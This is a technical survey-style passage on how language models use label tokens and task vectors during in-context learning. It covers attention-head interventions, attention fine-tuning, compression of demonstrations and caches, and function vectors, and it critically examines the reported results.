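Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, intervened on attention to labels. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B and gave it film reviews with arbitrary labels. In layer 15 of 32, one of the main directions of variation in the hidden states was close to words such as "negative" and "unhappy", although these words did not appear as labels. Sun and colleagues shifted activations along such a direction, patched the result into one head at a time, and measured how much the score of the correct label changed. About 5% of the model's 1,024 heads had a notable effect, most of them in layers 18 and 19, and these heads attended mainly to label tokens.

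They then exchanged the attention that these heads gave to the two labels. Doing this in 20 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 11.33%, while exchanging attention between random pieces of text left it at 99.33%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was usually choosing the wrong label rather than guessing. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and the answer. The effect was smaller in other models. Changing 18 heads in Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy to 50.49%, and changing 50 in Qwen2-72B reduced it to 64.35%.

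To improve the model, Sun and colleagues trained only the 32 most influential heads, updating their query, key, value and output matrices. The training data came from 17 datasets, with the original labels replaced by random numbers, characters and words. The table compares this with training every weight and training 32 random heads. The first column of results is an average over four tasks that were not in the training data, and the second is accuracy without demonstrations on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

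| Mistral-7B | Four classification tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.67% | 52.46% |
| All weights trained | 73.25% | 31.14% |
| 32 random heads trained | 75.69% | 39.13% |
| 32 selected heads trained | 83.65% | 52.43% |

Training the selected heads worked best and preserved the model's general knowledge. But training random heads gave about half of the improvement, so training on relabelled data helps even when the heads are chosen arbitrarily. In another comparison, Sun and colleagues give a lower average of 71.69% for the random heads, with the other figures unchanged. The accuracies for the individual tasks support the higher average.

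The training changed both where the heads attend and what they copy. It also improved tasks without fixed labels, such as working out from four examples how to modify a list of numbers, where average accuracy rose from 69.80% to 80.04%. Attention to label tokens alone therefore cannot explain the gain.

### Training attention directly

*Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* introduces attention behaviour fine-tuning (ABFT), which targets that attention directly by updating only the matrices that produce query and key vectors. In terms of the logistic regression, ABFT changes the features and coefficients, while anchor reweighting adds only an intercept. ABFT can therefore direct a head to "Positive" for praise and "Negative" for complaints, which a constant intercept cannot do.

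ABFT ignores the model's answer during training. For each prompt, it looks at the attention $\alpha_i$ from the last position to each label token and skips any head whose total attention to them is at most $k/(k+\log n)$, for $k$ demonstrations and $n$ tokens. With four demonstrations and 200 tokens, the threshold is about 0.43 if the logarithm is natural. For every other head, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = A\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}\alpha_i + B\sum_{i\in\text{right}}(1-\alpha_i),$$

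where "right" and "wrong" refer to label tokens that do or do not match the query's correct label. If a head gives 0.10 and 0.15 to the two right tokens and 0.30 and 0.05 to the two wrong ones, then with $A=0.5$ and $B=1$ the loss is $0.5\times0.35 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.925$. Moving 0.10 from a wrong token to a right one lowers it by 0.15.

Cho and colleagues trained nine models separately on each of eight datasets, with 512 labelled queries per dataset. The table gives the average accuracies for five of the models.

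| Model | Unchanged | Contextual calibration | ABFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 50.13% | 48.07% | 67.74% |
| Falcon3 7B | 67.55% | 66.70% | 79.59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.60% | 62.02% | 80.20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.29% | 72.30% | 79.64% |
| s1.1 32B | 78.77% | 78.02% | 81.02% |

ABFT raised the average for each of the nine models, while calibration lowered it for all of them. The comparison favours ABFT because it learns from the correct labels, which calibration doesn't use. ABFT's gains were much smaller in the models that were already accurate.

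Both terms of the loss were necessary. In Llama 3 8B, only penalizing wrong attention reduced accuracy to 58.79%, and only rewarding right attention gave 63.54%, both worse than no training. Cho and colleagues found that the penalty alone spreads attention away from labels, while the reward alone makes more and more heads attend to labels. Training every head to attend to labels, without the threshold, gave 70.39%, so few-shot classification evidently needs some heads that do something else.

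Ordinary fine-tuning on the final answer still did better than ABFT on the dataset used for training. It brought Qwen2.5 32B to 82.09% accuracy, compared with 79.64% for ABFT, but took 2.6 times as long. On other datasets, both methods reduced accuracy, from 75.29% to 62.24% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 64.96% with ABFT.

Ordinary fine-tuning also provides some indirect evidence for the anchor account. In GPT2-XL trained on film reviews, attention shifted to the correct label tokens even though the loss had no attention term. But ABFT's success may not come entirely from better reading of the labels, because Cho and colleagues trained the query and key matrices in every layer, and the loss from a high layer also changes the layers below it. The model may have learned to encode the reviews better or to store clearer information in the label tokens.

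Training attention can go wrong if the training objective doesn't specify which labels are correct. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to make its attention differ as much as possible between prompts with correct labels and prompts with shuffled ones. The average distance between the two attention patterns rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost the maximum of $\sqrt2$. However, heads attended most to a label token in only 26% of cases, down from 58%, and attended more often to formatting and ordinary words instead. On multiple-choice questions, the model answered no better with correct demonstrations than with shuffled ones, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.9%.

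These numbers make the evidence that this training damaged the use of demonstrations look stronger than it is. Models that He and Hu fine-tuned without the attention target also had almost no advantage from correct demonstrations on the multiple-choice questions. On two-class tasks with arbitrary labels, the model with the attention target had the largest advantage, 35.2 percentage points, compared with 18.8 after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. He and Hu measured the shift away from label tokens on the multiple-choice prompts, so it is unclear whether the model also read labels less often on the two-class tasks.

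## Compressing demonstrations to their label tokens

If label tokens hold what a model needs from the demonstrations, we should be able to delete the rest of each demonstration once the model has processed it. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT2-XL and GPT-J to test the anchor account and make classification faster.

Causal attention makes the deletion possible because a label token's vectors don't depend on the text to be classified, which comes later. One can therefore save the vectors and reuse them for thousands of reviews. The saved vectors still reflect the deleted text, because the label "Positive" attended to words such as "warm" and "superb" before the deletion.

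The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations alone.
2. Save the vectors at the chosen tokens in every layer, and discard the rest.
3. Run the model on a new text, placing the saved vectors in front of it in each layer so that attention heads can read them.
4. Repeat the third step for every further text.

The attention heads in each layer read that layer's own vectors, so GPT2-XL needs 48 vectors for each saved token, one per layer.

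At first, Wang and colleagues saved only the vectors at the label tokens. The model then gave common words such as "the" higher probability than the labels, and accuracy fell sharply. They concluded that the model needs the formatting to determine what kind of answer to give, so they also saved the vectors at words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

This addition makes the result harder to interpret because the formatting includes the colon before each label, which Cho and colleagues found to represent the review better than the label token does. The compressed prompt may therefore retain review content in the colon, the label token, or both.

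### Accuracy and the baselines

Wang and colleagues compared the compressed prompt with three others of about the same length. The text-only prompt contains the formatting and labels as ordinary text, roughly "Review: Sentiment: Positive", so the model never processes the demonstration reviews. The random-word prompt keeps the saved vectors of the formatting but replaces the label vectors with those of randomly chosen other words. The third prompt, a stronger baseline, is the random-word prompt with the highest label loyalty out of twenty sets of random words. The table gives their 2023 results as percentages, averaged over four datasets with one demonstration per class.

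| Prompt | GPT2-XL accuracy | Label loyalty | Word loyalty | GPT-J accuracy | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.90 | 100 | 100 | 56.82 | 100 | 100 |
| Text only | 38.77 | 51.05 | 36.65 | 40.83 | 53.45 | 43.85 |
| Random words | 39.96 | 48.96 | 5.59 | 31.51 | 49.03 | 2.16 |
| Best of twenty random sets | 41.72 | 57.52 | 4.49 | 52.34 | 71.10 | 11.36 |
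| Labels and formatting | 45.04 | 79.47 | 62.17 | 55.59 | 89.06 | 75.04 |

Compression lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points in GPT2-XL and 1.2 in GPT-J. It changed GPT-J's label for 11% of the texts, but accuracy fell by less because some of these changes corrected mistakes or replaced one wrong label with another.

The text-only baseline, a prompt with labels but no reviews, tests whether the model needs only a list of permitted answers in the right format. The model needs more than that, since the saved vectors recover 48% of the accuracy that GPT2-XL loses with the text-only prompt, and 92% of what GPT-J loses. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information from the reviews. The comparison may exaggerate how much they contain, because such a strange prompt could lower accuracy for other reasons.

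The random-word baseline tests whether vectors from a few random words in the demonstrations work as well as those from the label words. They work less well, but the random set also leaves out the names of the labels. The very low word loyalty suggests that the model was no longer predicting labels at all. Some of the advantage of label tokens must therefore come from their identity rather than the information gathered in them.

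The best random sets also kept GPT-J within about three points of the accuracy it reached with the label tokens. The model could have used the colons, the selected words or its own associations between texts and labels. A condition without demonstrations would have shown how much of the 52.34% depended on the prompt.

None of the baselines separates the information gathered at the labels from the information gathered at the colons. One could separate them by combining the formatting vectors from a normal run with the label vectors from a run in which the labels can't attend to the demonstrations. The model would then have the format, the label names and the content stored at the colons, so any drop in performance compared with the normal compressed prompt would measure the content stored at the labels.

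### How much memory compression saves

A model normally keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the prompt.

The AGNews prompt has four demonstrations with 151 tokens in total. If "Article:" and "Answer:" are two tokens each and every label is one token, compression keeps five tokens per demonstration, or 20 in all, and removes 87% of the total. The published count may cover only the article texts, without formatting and labels, in which case the demonstrations would total 171 tokens and compression would remove 88%.

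For each token, GPT2-XL stores a key and a value of 1,600 numbers each in all 48 layers, or 153,600 numbers in total. At two bytes per number, the full demonstrations take up 46.4 megabytes and the compressed ones 6.1. The cache for the article to be classified, which averages 37 tokens, adds 11.4 megabytes, so compression reduces the total by 70%, from 57.8 to 17.5 megabytes.

The saving is much smaller when many texts share the same demonstrations. If a server classifies 100 articles at once and keeps one copy of the demonstrations for all of them, it needs about 1,183 megabytes with the full demonstrations and 1,143 with the compressed ones, only 3% less. Compression matters more when the demonstrations are long or when a server has to keep many different prompts ready.

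Memory is also the easier part to reduce by other means. In *AnchorKV*, Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues (2026) report making the cache twenty times smaller without discarding any tokens. Their method stores a few entries exactly and approximates each of the others from the most similar exact entry. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it retained 99% of the full-cache score. They call the exact entries anchors, but these have no particular connection with labels.

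### The speed-up and what it was measured against

Wang and colleagues report that compression made classification 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast.

| | SST-2 | EmoC | TREC | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the demonstrations | 18 | 53 | 61 | 151 |
| Tokens in the text to be classified | 19 | 12 | 7 | 37 |
| Speed-up, GPT2-XL | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Speed-up, GPT-J | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

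"Label Words Are Anchors" relates the speed-up partly to the ratio of demonstration length to input length, but this ratio is highest for TREC, where the speed-up is moderate. Demonstration length alone ranks the datasets in order of speed-up for both models. The speed-up is also much smaller than the reduction in tokens. For TREC, the model processes 7 tokens of question text instead of 68, but GPT2-XL runs only 1.5 times as fast, probably because a GPU processes short prompts in parallel and has fixed costs for each run.

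The paper describes these figures as improvements over "the original ICL" but doesn't specify whether the original model reprocessed the demonstrations for every text. *Anchor-based Large Language Models* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) follows the same set-up and describes it as a comparison between caching and not caching. If that is right, an ordinary cache of the full demonstrations would provide most of the speed-up without changing any answers.

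Pang and colleagues measured the speedup from compression using their own models and question-answering tasks whose demonstrations averaged 334 tokens. Compared with no caching, their compressed cache was 1.7 times as fast on average and 3.5 times as fast on the task with the longest demonstrations. Compared with a full cache, it was only 1.03 times as fast on average and at most 1.14 times. No one has published the same comparison for the label-token method, but its prompts were shorter, so its advantage over a full cache is unlikely to be larger. The advantage could be larger with prompts of many thousands of tokens, because reading a large cache takes time.

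### Training a model to use anchor tokens

Most text contains no labels, so Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to store the content of each passage in an anchor token at its end. They continued its pretraining on about a billion tokens of ordinary text while restricting its attention. An anchor token could attend only to its own passage. Other tokens could attend to earlier tokens in their own passage and to the anchors of previous passages. If a passage depended on an earlier one, the model had to get that information through an anchor.

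They trained two versions, one that uses the full stops already in the text as anchors and one that adds a special token at the end of each sentence. In the tests, the second version added just one token at the end of each demonstration, so the model could discard all but five tokens. The full-stop version kept 32 tokens on average. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight question-answering tasks.

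| Model | No demonstrations | Five, with full attention | Five, anchors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 65.8% | 69.1% | 52.1% |
| Trained, full stops as anchors | 64.6% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Trained, added token as anchor | 65.1% | 68.5% | 67.5% |

Pang and colleagues emphasize that the second version saves 99% of the cache and loses one point of accuracy. But the first column shows that five demonstrations raise this model's accuracy by only 3.4 points, of which the anchors preserve 2.4, or about 70%. The full-stop version keeps more tokens but preserves less than a third of the gain. One likely reason is that its anchors divide a demonstration into separate sentences, so no single anchor has access to both the question and the answer.

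The original Llama 2 did much worse with anchors only than with no demonstrations at all. It had evidently not learned to rely on the ends of passages in the way the mask required. Training therefore created most of this ability, so the trained models' success is weak evidence that GPT-J already stores reviews in its labels. The original model's failure is also weak evidence against the idea that label tokens store demonstrations. The tasks were different, and the mask stopped tokens within the demonstrations from attending normally, whereas Wang and colleagues let the model process the demonstrations as usual before deleting anything.

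The placement of the anchors mattered a lot. Accuracy was 67.5% with an anchor at the end of each demonstration, 57.6% with one after every tenth token, and 57.8% with anchors at random places. Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that anchors belong at meaningful boundaries. But they had trained the model with anchors at the ends of sentences, so the lower accuracy could also be due to testing it on placements it wasn't trained on. Training a separate model for each placement would distinguish between these explanations.

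Compression reduces quality more when the details of a text matter. In German-to-English translation, the version with added tokens fell from 82.4 to 78.0 on a standard quality score when it kept only anchors. Keeping the whole German source text as well raised the score to 80.0. A classifier needs only the topic or opinion of a demonstration, which is much easier to fit into one token than the wording of a sentence.

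### Demonstrations with images and proteins

Images and proteins can take up hundreds or thousands of tokens, so compression is more useful for them than for short reviews. *AIM* (Gao, Cao and Li, 2024) compresses demonstrations for models that process both images and text. It runs the model on each demonstration separately, keeps the final vectors at the text tokens and drops those at the image tokens. Text tokens that come after the image can attend to it, so their vectors can contain information about it.

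These vectors come from the end of the model's computation, and the model can't use them directly as input. The researchers train a small projection with 17 million parameters to convert them, leaving the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues avoid this step by saving a vector for every layer. But the image method processes each demonstration independently, so one can store demonstrations separately and combine them as needed. With ordinary saved label vectors, replacing the first demonstration can change the vectors of all the later ones.

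The method keeps less than 10% of the tokens on average, and Gao and colleagues report that it performs as well as or better than the uncompressed models. One of the two models was trained only on single images, so an uncompressed prompt with many images was unfamiliar to it. Compression may have helped by removing those images, even if the text tokens retained little of the images' content. The method also keeps the instruction and the whole answer, which could be a full caption, so it does not test whether a single label token can store a demonstration's content.

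In *ProtTeX-CC*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to questions about protein function. Their base model, ProtTeX, represents a protein with one series of tokens for its amino acids and another for its structure. They fine-tuned the model to merge the two series, which halves the number of tokens per protein. They then froze the model and trained a single projection layer for the last tokens of each demonstration. Keeping 16 of these tokens reduces a demonstration from an average of 751 tokens to 16.

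The researchers scored answers by how many of the biological keywords they shared with the correct answer. On proteins similar to the training data, the score rose from 71.73 for the original model, ProtTeX, without demonstrations to 72.93 with sixteen compressed demonstrations. On a dataset of less familiar proteins, it rose from 19.64 to 21.99. Both comparisons are with using no demonstrations, so they don't show how much compression lowers the score relative to full demonstrations. ProtTeX can fit only one uncompressed demonstration into its prompt, and adding it lowers the score on the second dataset to 8.62, probably because the model was trained on one protein at a time.

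For the main result, Fan and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled the query. Random demonstrations still gave about three quarters of the improvement on the less familiar proteins, with a score of 21.42, so most of the benefit did not depend on a close match between the stored proteins and the new one. The compressed tokens may mainly have conveyed the kind of answer expected, and the projection layer may have learned part of this during training. Replacing the vectors with ones from demonstrations whose answers were shuffled would help show whether the vectors' content matters.

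### Separators as natural storage

A method that works without training is better evidence of where models normally store information than one that requires it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, observed that punctuation marks and line breaks receive a surprising amount of attention. Their method removes everything from the cache except these separators, the first few tokens of the text and a window of recent tokens.

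The method was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct without changing the model's weights. The table shows each version's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the share of the cache it used. Each prompt contained eight worked examples.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy | Share of cache |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.79% | 100% |
| First tokens and 256 recent ones | 69.67% | 26% |
| First tokens and 380 recent ones | 70.89% | 48% |
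| First tokens, 256 recent ones and separators | 77.18% | 47% |

Keeping only the 256 most recent tokens lowered accuracy, and adding the separators recovered over 90% of that loss. Using the same space for additional recent tokens recovered little. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, keeping the separators reduced the cache to 45% of its full size and lowered accuracy from 65.72% to 64.68%. Keeping tokens at regular intervals instead of separators gave clearly worse results.

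High attention alone could explain part of this, because if heads normally place much of their attention on separators, removing the separators disturbs the model even if they contain nothing about the text. In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues hid a fact in a long passage. The model could usually retrieve it even though the cache no longer contained the words that stated it, so the separators, or other tokens still in the cache, must have carried some of its content.

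These results support the idea that models store information at natural text boundaries, which fits the role of colons and other template tokens better than a special role for labels. The worked examples end in a number followed by punctuation, and the method keeps the punctuation but drops the number once the number leaves the recent window. Like a full stop, a label token may gather information simply because it comes right after the text it could summarize.

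Training can strengthen this kind of storage. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for 200 steps with the restricted attention, it scored 77.63% on a stricter version of the mathematics test, compared with 77.26% for the original model with its full cache. But the original model had received no extra training, so some of the improvement may have come from the training data.

For computer code, *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) found that line breaks make up 78.2% of the points where attention gathers in CodeLlama 7B, but warned that keeping only these natural boundaries could lose information. Its method adds an artificial anchor to each line and trains the model to collect the line's content there, much as Pang and colleagues did for sentences.

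## Label tokens, task vectors and function vector heads

The compression methods keep at least one token for each demonstration, but Hendel and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), replaced all the demonstrations with a single vector. They took this task vector from the end of a few-shot prompt and inserted it into a prompt without demonstrations, and the model could still do many of the tasks. Todd and colleagues built a similar vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a function vector.

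These results seem to conflict with the anchor account. If label tokens store the demonstrations, a prompt with eight reviews has eight stores, and the model reads from them at the last colon for each new review. If the model instead compresses the demonstrations into a task vector, it holds one description of the whole task at the last colon and no longer needs the label tokens once that description has formed.

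The two accounts disagree about whether the last colon ever holds a task description that would work equally well for a different query. A vector that only marks the third review as a complaint would not count, because it would give the wrong answer for a favourable review.

### How to extract a task

To extract a task vector for antonyms, one can give the model the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →" and save the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. This vector then replaces the one at the arrow in a new prompt, "big →". If the model answers "small", the saved vector encoded the task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the saved vector contains no explicit information about the new word, because it comes from a prompt with a different query. The study counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model performs about as well with the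 vector as with demonstrations, and better than with neither.

Hendel and colleagues' results varied widely between tasks. In Pythia 12B, the task vector raised accuracy at naming the last item of a list from 9% to 98%, compared with 100% for ordinary demonstrations. At naming the previous letter of the alphabet, it reached only 24%, compared with 42% for ordinary demonstrations. They also extracted many vectors for each task, using different demonstrations and dummy queries, and found that each task's vectors formed a separate cluster.

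Function vectors start from individual heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe the procedure they adopted from Todd and colleagues. For each task $t$, they average a head's output over many normal prompts to get $\bar a^t$. They then shuffle the labels in other prompts, so the demonstrations no longer teach the task, and replace the head's output with that average. The head's function vector score is

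$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. Heads with high scores are function vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector.

A function vector is averaged over prompts with different queries, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. What remains is common to the whole task, so the vector works for other queries by construction.

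Both tests show that an inserted vector is sufficient, but not that the model relies on such a vector in an ordinary prompt, where it can still attend to the label tokens. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) adds that researchers know little about how an inserted vector interacts with later parts of the model.

### Copying the last position or the label positions

Zheng and colleagues tested both accounts in LLaMA-7B by copying vectors from either the last position or the label positions. They used the capitals and string-length tasks from their saliency maps. One demonstration raised accuracy at naming capitals from 0 to 70%, and further ones added little. Accuracy at classifying strings by length took more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80%.

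The preprint calls the vectors at the label positions "distributed rule vectors". Each is a local task vector, unlike the global task vector at the end of the prompt. The figures here are from the 2024 preprint, and a revised version appeared in Findings of ACL 2026.

On the capitals task, copying the last-position vector from a prompt with three or more demonstrations let the model do as well as it did with the demonstrations themselves. The same procedure left accuracy near 50%, which is chance level, on the main string-length task.

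After computing saliency maps, Zheng and colleagues copied the answers' vectors from one prompt into the label positions of another prompt with random answers. The strings in the two prompts also differed, so the label identities alone would not have been enough to teach the rule. The table gives the accuracies for several classification rules, including two versions of the string-length task. The averaged vector comes from several prompts, and the single vector comes from one prompt with matching demonstrations.

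| Rule | Normal prompt | Last position, averaged | Last position, single | Label positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b, longer than five | 78% | 61% | 57% | 66% |
| Strings of all letters, longer than five | 72% | 56% | 54% | 63% |
| Digit is at least 5 | 64% | 62% | 55% | 60% |
| Points with y ≥ x, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| Points with y ≥ x, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 55% | 61% |

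Copying the label positions recovers between 43% and 71% of the accuracy above chance and does better than the single vector from the last position on every rule. On digits, the averaged vector reaches 62% and the label positions 60% in Zheng and colleagues' table, although they write that copying the label positions beats the averaged vector on every rule. On strings of a and b, the averaged vector is well above chance and five points behind the label positions. The preprint's conclusion that no task vector exists for these rules is therefore too strong.

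The averaged vector has the advantage of combining information from the demonstrations of several prompts, while patching label positions benefits from the researchers having copied a vector for every demonstration rather than one for the whole prompt. Accuracy rose as the researchers patched more label positions. We would expect this if each demonstration contributes something, but also if more vectors can hold more information. A fairer comparison would save several vectors from the last position, each from a different dummy query, and give the model access to all of them.

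Resetting the answer positions in a normal prompt provides some evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison. Accuracy fell gradually as Zheng and colleagues reset more of these positions. If the model had relied on one demonstration, we would expect accuracy to drop suddenly when they reset that demonstration's answer position.

### What the local vectors contain

Zheng and colleagues next tested whether a local vector stores the length of its string or something more abstract. They used demixed principal component analysis, a method from neuroscience that looks for separate directions for separate variables, to find the directions in which label-token vectors varied with string length. They then deleted everything along those directions.

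Deleting this information in the early layers hurt accuracy, but deleting it in middle layers such as layer 13 did little harm, even though copying the label vectors worked best there. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain a high-level abstraction of the rule that no longer depends on the exact length.

That abstraction could be the class of the string, short or long. All strings of six or more characters have the label 1, so length and label vary partly together, and the method has to assign the shared variation to one of them. If it assigned the difference between short and long to the label, deleting the length directions would have left the class in place. A later head could not then distinguish a seven-letter string from a nine-letter one, but it would still match either with a new long string.

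This reading agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly changes the answer. It also makes "rule vector" a slightly misleading name, because a label token that stores "long" together with "1" holds one classified example. The rule exists only in how later heads use all the examples.

### From several local vectors to one global vector

In the capitals task, Zheng and colleagues found that copying the label positions improved performance most in earlier layers, while copying the last position improved it most in later ones. They infer that the local vectors merge into a global one. They found no such transition in the string-length task, where the local vectors apparently contribute to each answer without first forming a description that works for other strings.

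The two accounts could therefore describe successive stages, with the model forming a task vector from information at the label tokens. Alternatively, the mechanism could depend on the task, with a global vector for capitals and local vectors for string length. A model could also use both in the same prompt, through different attention heads.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence for successive stages. They computed saliency maps for a language model on prompts made of examples, each with an input, an arrow and an output. In layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own input–output pair. In layer 12, the last arrow drew on all the output tokens. Inserting a task vector worked best one layer later, in layer 13.

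The architecture partly determines this order, but it doesn't require the best insertion point to come just after the model reads the output tokens. If the model had built its task vector mostly from the earlier arrows, the two could have been many layers apart. The timing is therefore good evidence that reading the labels helps form the vector, at least for tasks in which a task vector works.

### What one vector cannot hold

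Dong and colleagues also explain why a task vector might fail. They propose that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration, a weighted sum of the original ones. They derived this from small transformers that use linear attention (attention without the softmax) and were trained to predict $y = Wx$ from example pairs.

If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations and $\beta$ contains the weights, the blended demonstration has the input $X\beta$ and the output $Y\beta$. From this one example, the simplest such transformer can only estimate the matrix

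$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, so every prediction lies along the same direction, $Y\beta$, and the query can change only the prediction's size and sign.

A task that maps pairs of words in both directions should then be impossible. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W' = ab^\top$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Then $y = a(b\cdot x)$ and $x = a(b\cdot y)$, so both vectors are multiples of $a$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the mapping twice must return the original vector, so $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$.

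Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. In the mixed version of each task, some examples applied a mapping and others applied its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b".

| Task | One direction, demonstrations | One direction, task vector | Mixed, demonstrations | Mixed, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
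| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The task vector nearly matches the demonstrations in one direction but does much worse on the mixed versions. In the upper-case task, the model still produced the right letter but could not determine which case to use. The theory also predicts the two exceptions. For copying a letter ($y = x$), the task vector reached 98%, and for antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as $y = -x$, it reached 73%, compared with 83% for demonstrations.

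The pattern fits the prediction well, but the linear model can't be the whole explanation. A rank-one matrix has only one output direction, so it should also have trouble turning 26 different letters into 26 different capitals, which the task vector did with 91% accuracy. Llama must be using what it has already learned about letters, with the vector selecting an operation such as "make it a capital". A vector that selects one operation for every query would fail on the mixed tasks for a simpler reason, which is that the right operation depends on the input. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, no longer names the conjecture after a linear combination. It describes the task vector as one representative demonstration distilled from the original ones.

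Under either explanation, the ordinary few-shot prompt gives the model something that the task vector lacks, and separate label tokens could supply it. If the model stores "a" with "A" and "B" with "b" at different positions, a head processing "D" can attend to just the examples that begin with a capital.

The idea of a blended demonstration may also explain the difference between capitals and string length. Averaging "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" gives a blend of two countries paired with a blend of two cities, which is still a useful example of the relation. Suppose instead that praise and the label "foo" are both +1, and complaints and the label "bar" are both −1. An equal average of one demonstration of each kind is zero for both text and label, so it contains nothing about the rule. Subtracting the second demonstration from the first gives 2 for both, from which the rule can be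 recovered. But attention weights are never negative, so a single head that treats all label tokens alike can only average them. Several heads could produce a difference together, and the results for digits suggest that a global vector can sometimes hold a two-class rule.

Adding more task vectors helped only slightly. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate vector at each arrow of a prompt that also contained ordinary demonstrations. In Llama-13B with four demonstrations, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2% without any vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. Each vector came from a prompt with demonstrations in both directions, so each may have blended the directions in the same way.

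### Separating reviews and matching them to labels

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* that label reading and task vectors have the same effect on the vector at the last position. They distinguish two properties, separability and alignment. Separability is how well a straight boundary can divide the vectors of positive reviews from those of negative reviews. Alignment is whether the direction that separates the two groups matches the difference between the model's output vectors for the two labels.

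Suppose the vector at the last colon is $(1, 0)$ after every positive review and $(-1, 0)$ after every negative one, while the output vectors of "Positive" and "Negative" differ only in the second coordinate, which is larger for "Positive". The two classes are perfectly separable, but both labels get the same score after every review. If later layers turn the vectors into $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the model labels every review correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that accuracy on a two-class task cannot exceed the best possible separability, and that the model reaches this limit when the vectors are fully aligned with the labels.

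In Llama 2 70B with eight demonstrations, separability rose in the early layers and levelled off, and then alignment rose sharply. Without demonstrations, separability was nearly as high but alignment improved much less. The demonstrations therefore mostly help the model connect the distinction between reviews to the labels, and do little to help it distinguish the reviews in the first place. Yang and colleagues conclude from ablations that heads attending to the previous token drive separability, while induction heads and task vectors improve alignment.

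This common result does not establish a common mechanism. By their theorem, any change that brings accuracy close to its limit must leave the vectors well aligned at the end, so two quite different mechanisms would both improve alignment if they worked.

The comparison also leaves out that a reader head's output depends on the query. The head adds one vector after praise and another after a complaint, which can align the reviews directly. A task vector that is the same for every query moves all the reviews by the same amount, from $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ to, for example, $(1,3)$ and $(-1,3)$. This shift can help the model choose between the two labels only if later layers combine it with the query text, whereas a reader head has already made its comparison when it writes its output.

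Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, provide a theory of how a compact summary could guide later reading. Their model builds a function vector in steps. In layer $\ell$, each example $z_i$ contributes a small vector $\lambda_\ell$, and the layer averages these contributions:

$$\varphi_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_\ell(z_i, \Phi_{\ell-1}) .$$

The summary $\Phi_{\ell-1}$ combines the averages from all earlier layers and determines what each example contributes next. This helps when the possible tasks form a tree. With three levels of two-way choices, the tree has seven branching points, but any one task depends on only three of them. A model that can measure one thing per layer can measure the first branch and use the result to select the next measurement, while a one-layer model has to fix all its measurements at the start. For tasks drawn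 from a Gaussian distribution, however, Raj and Reddy show that extra layers don't help if total communication stays the same.

The theory doesn't help decide whether language models compress their demonstrations, because in its model the query can access the examples only through the function vector. The examples in that model can also use the shared summary at every layer, whereas in a language model the label "Positive" can't attend to the last colon, so its stored content can't depend on a summary that forms there.

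A partial summary at the last colon can still determine what the model reads from the label tokens. Qwen's repetition signal works roughly like this. It is a single direction at the last position that changes how much attention the reader heads give to the labels. It contains too little information to count as a task vector, but it shows that a compact signal about the whole prompt and separate storage at label tokens can be parts of the same process.

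### The kind of answer and the particular answer

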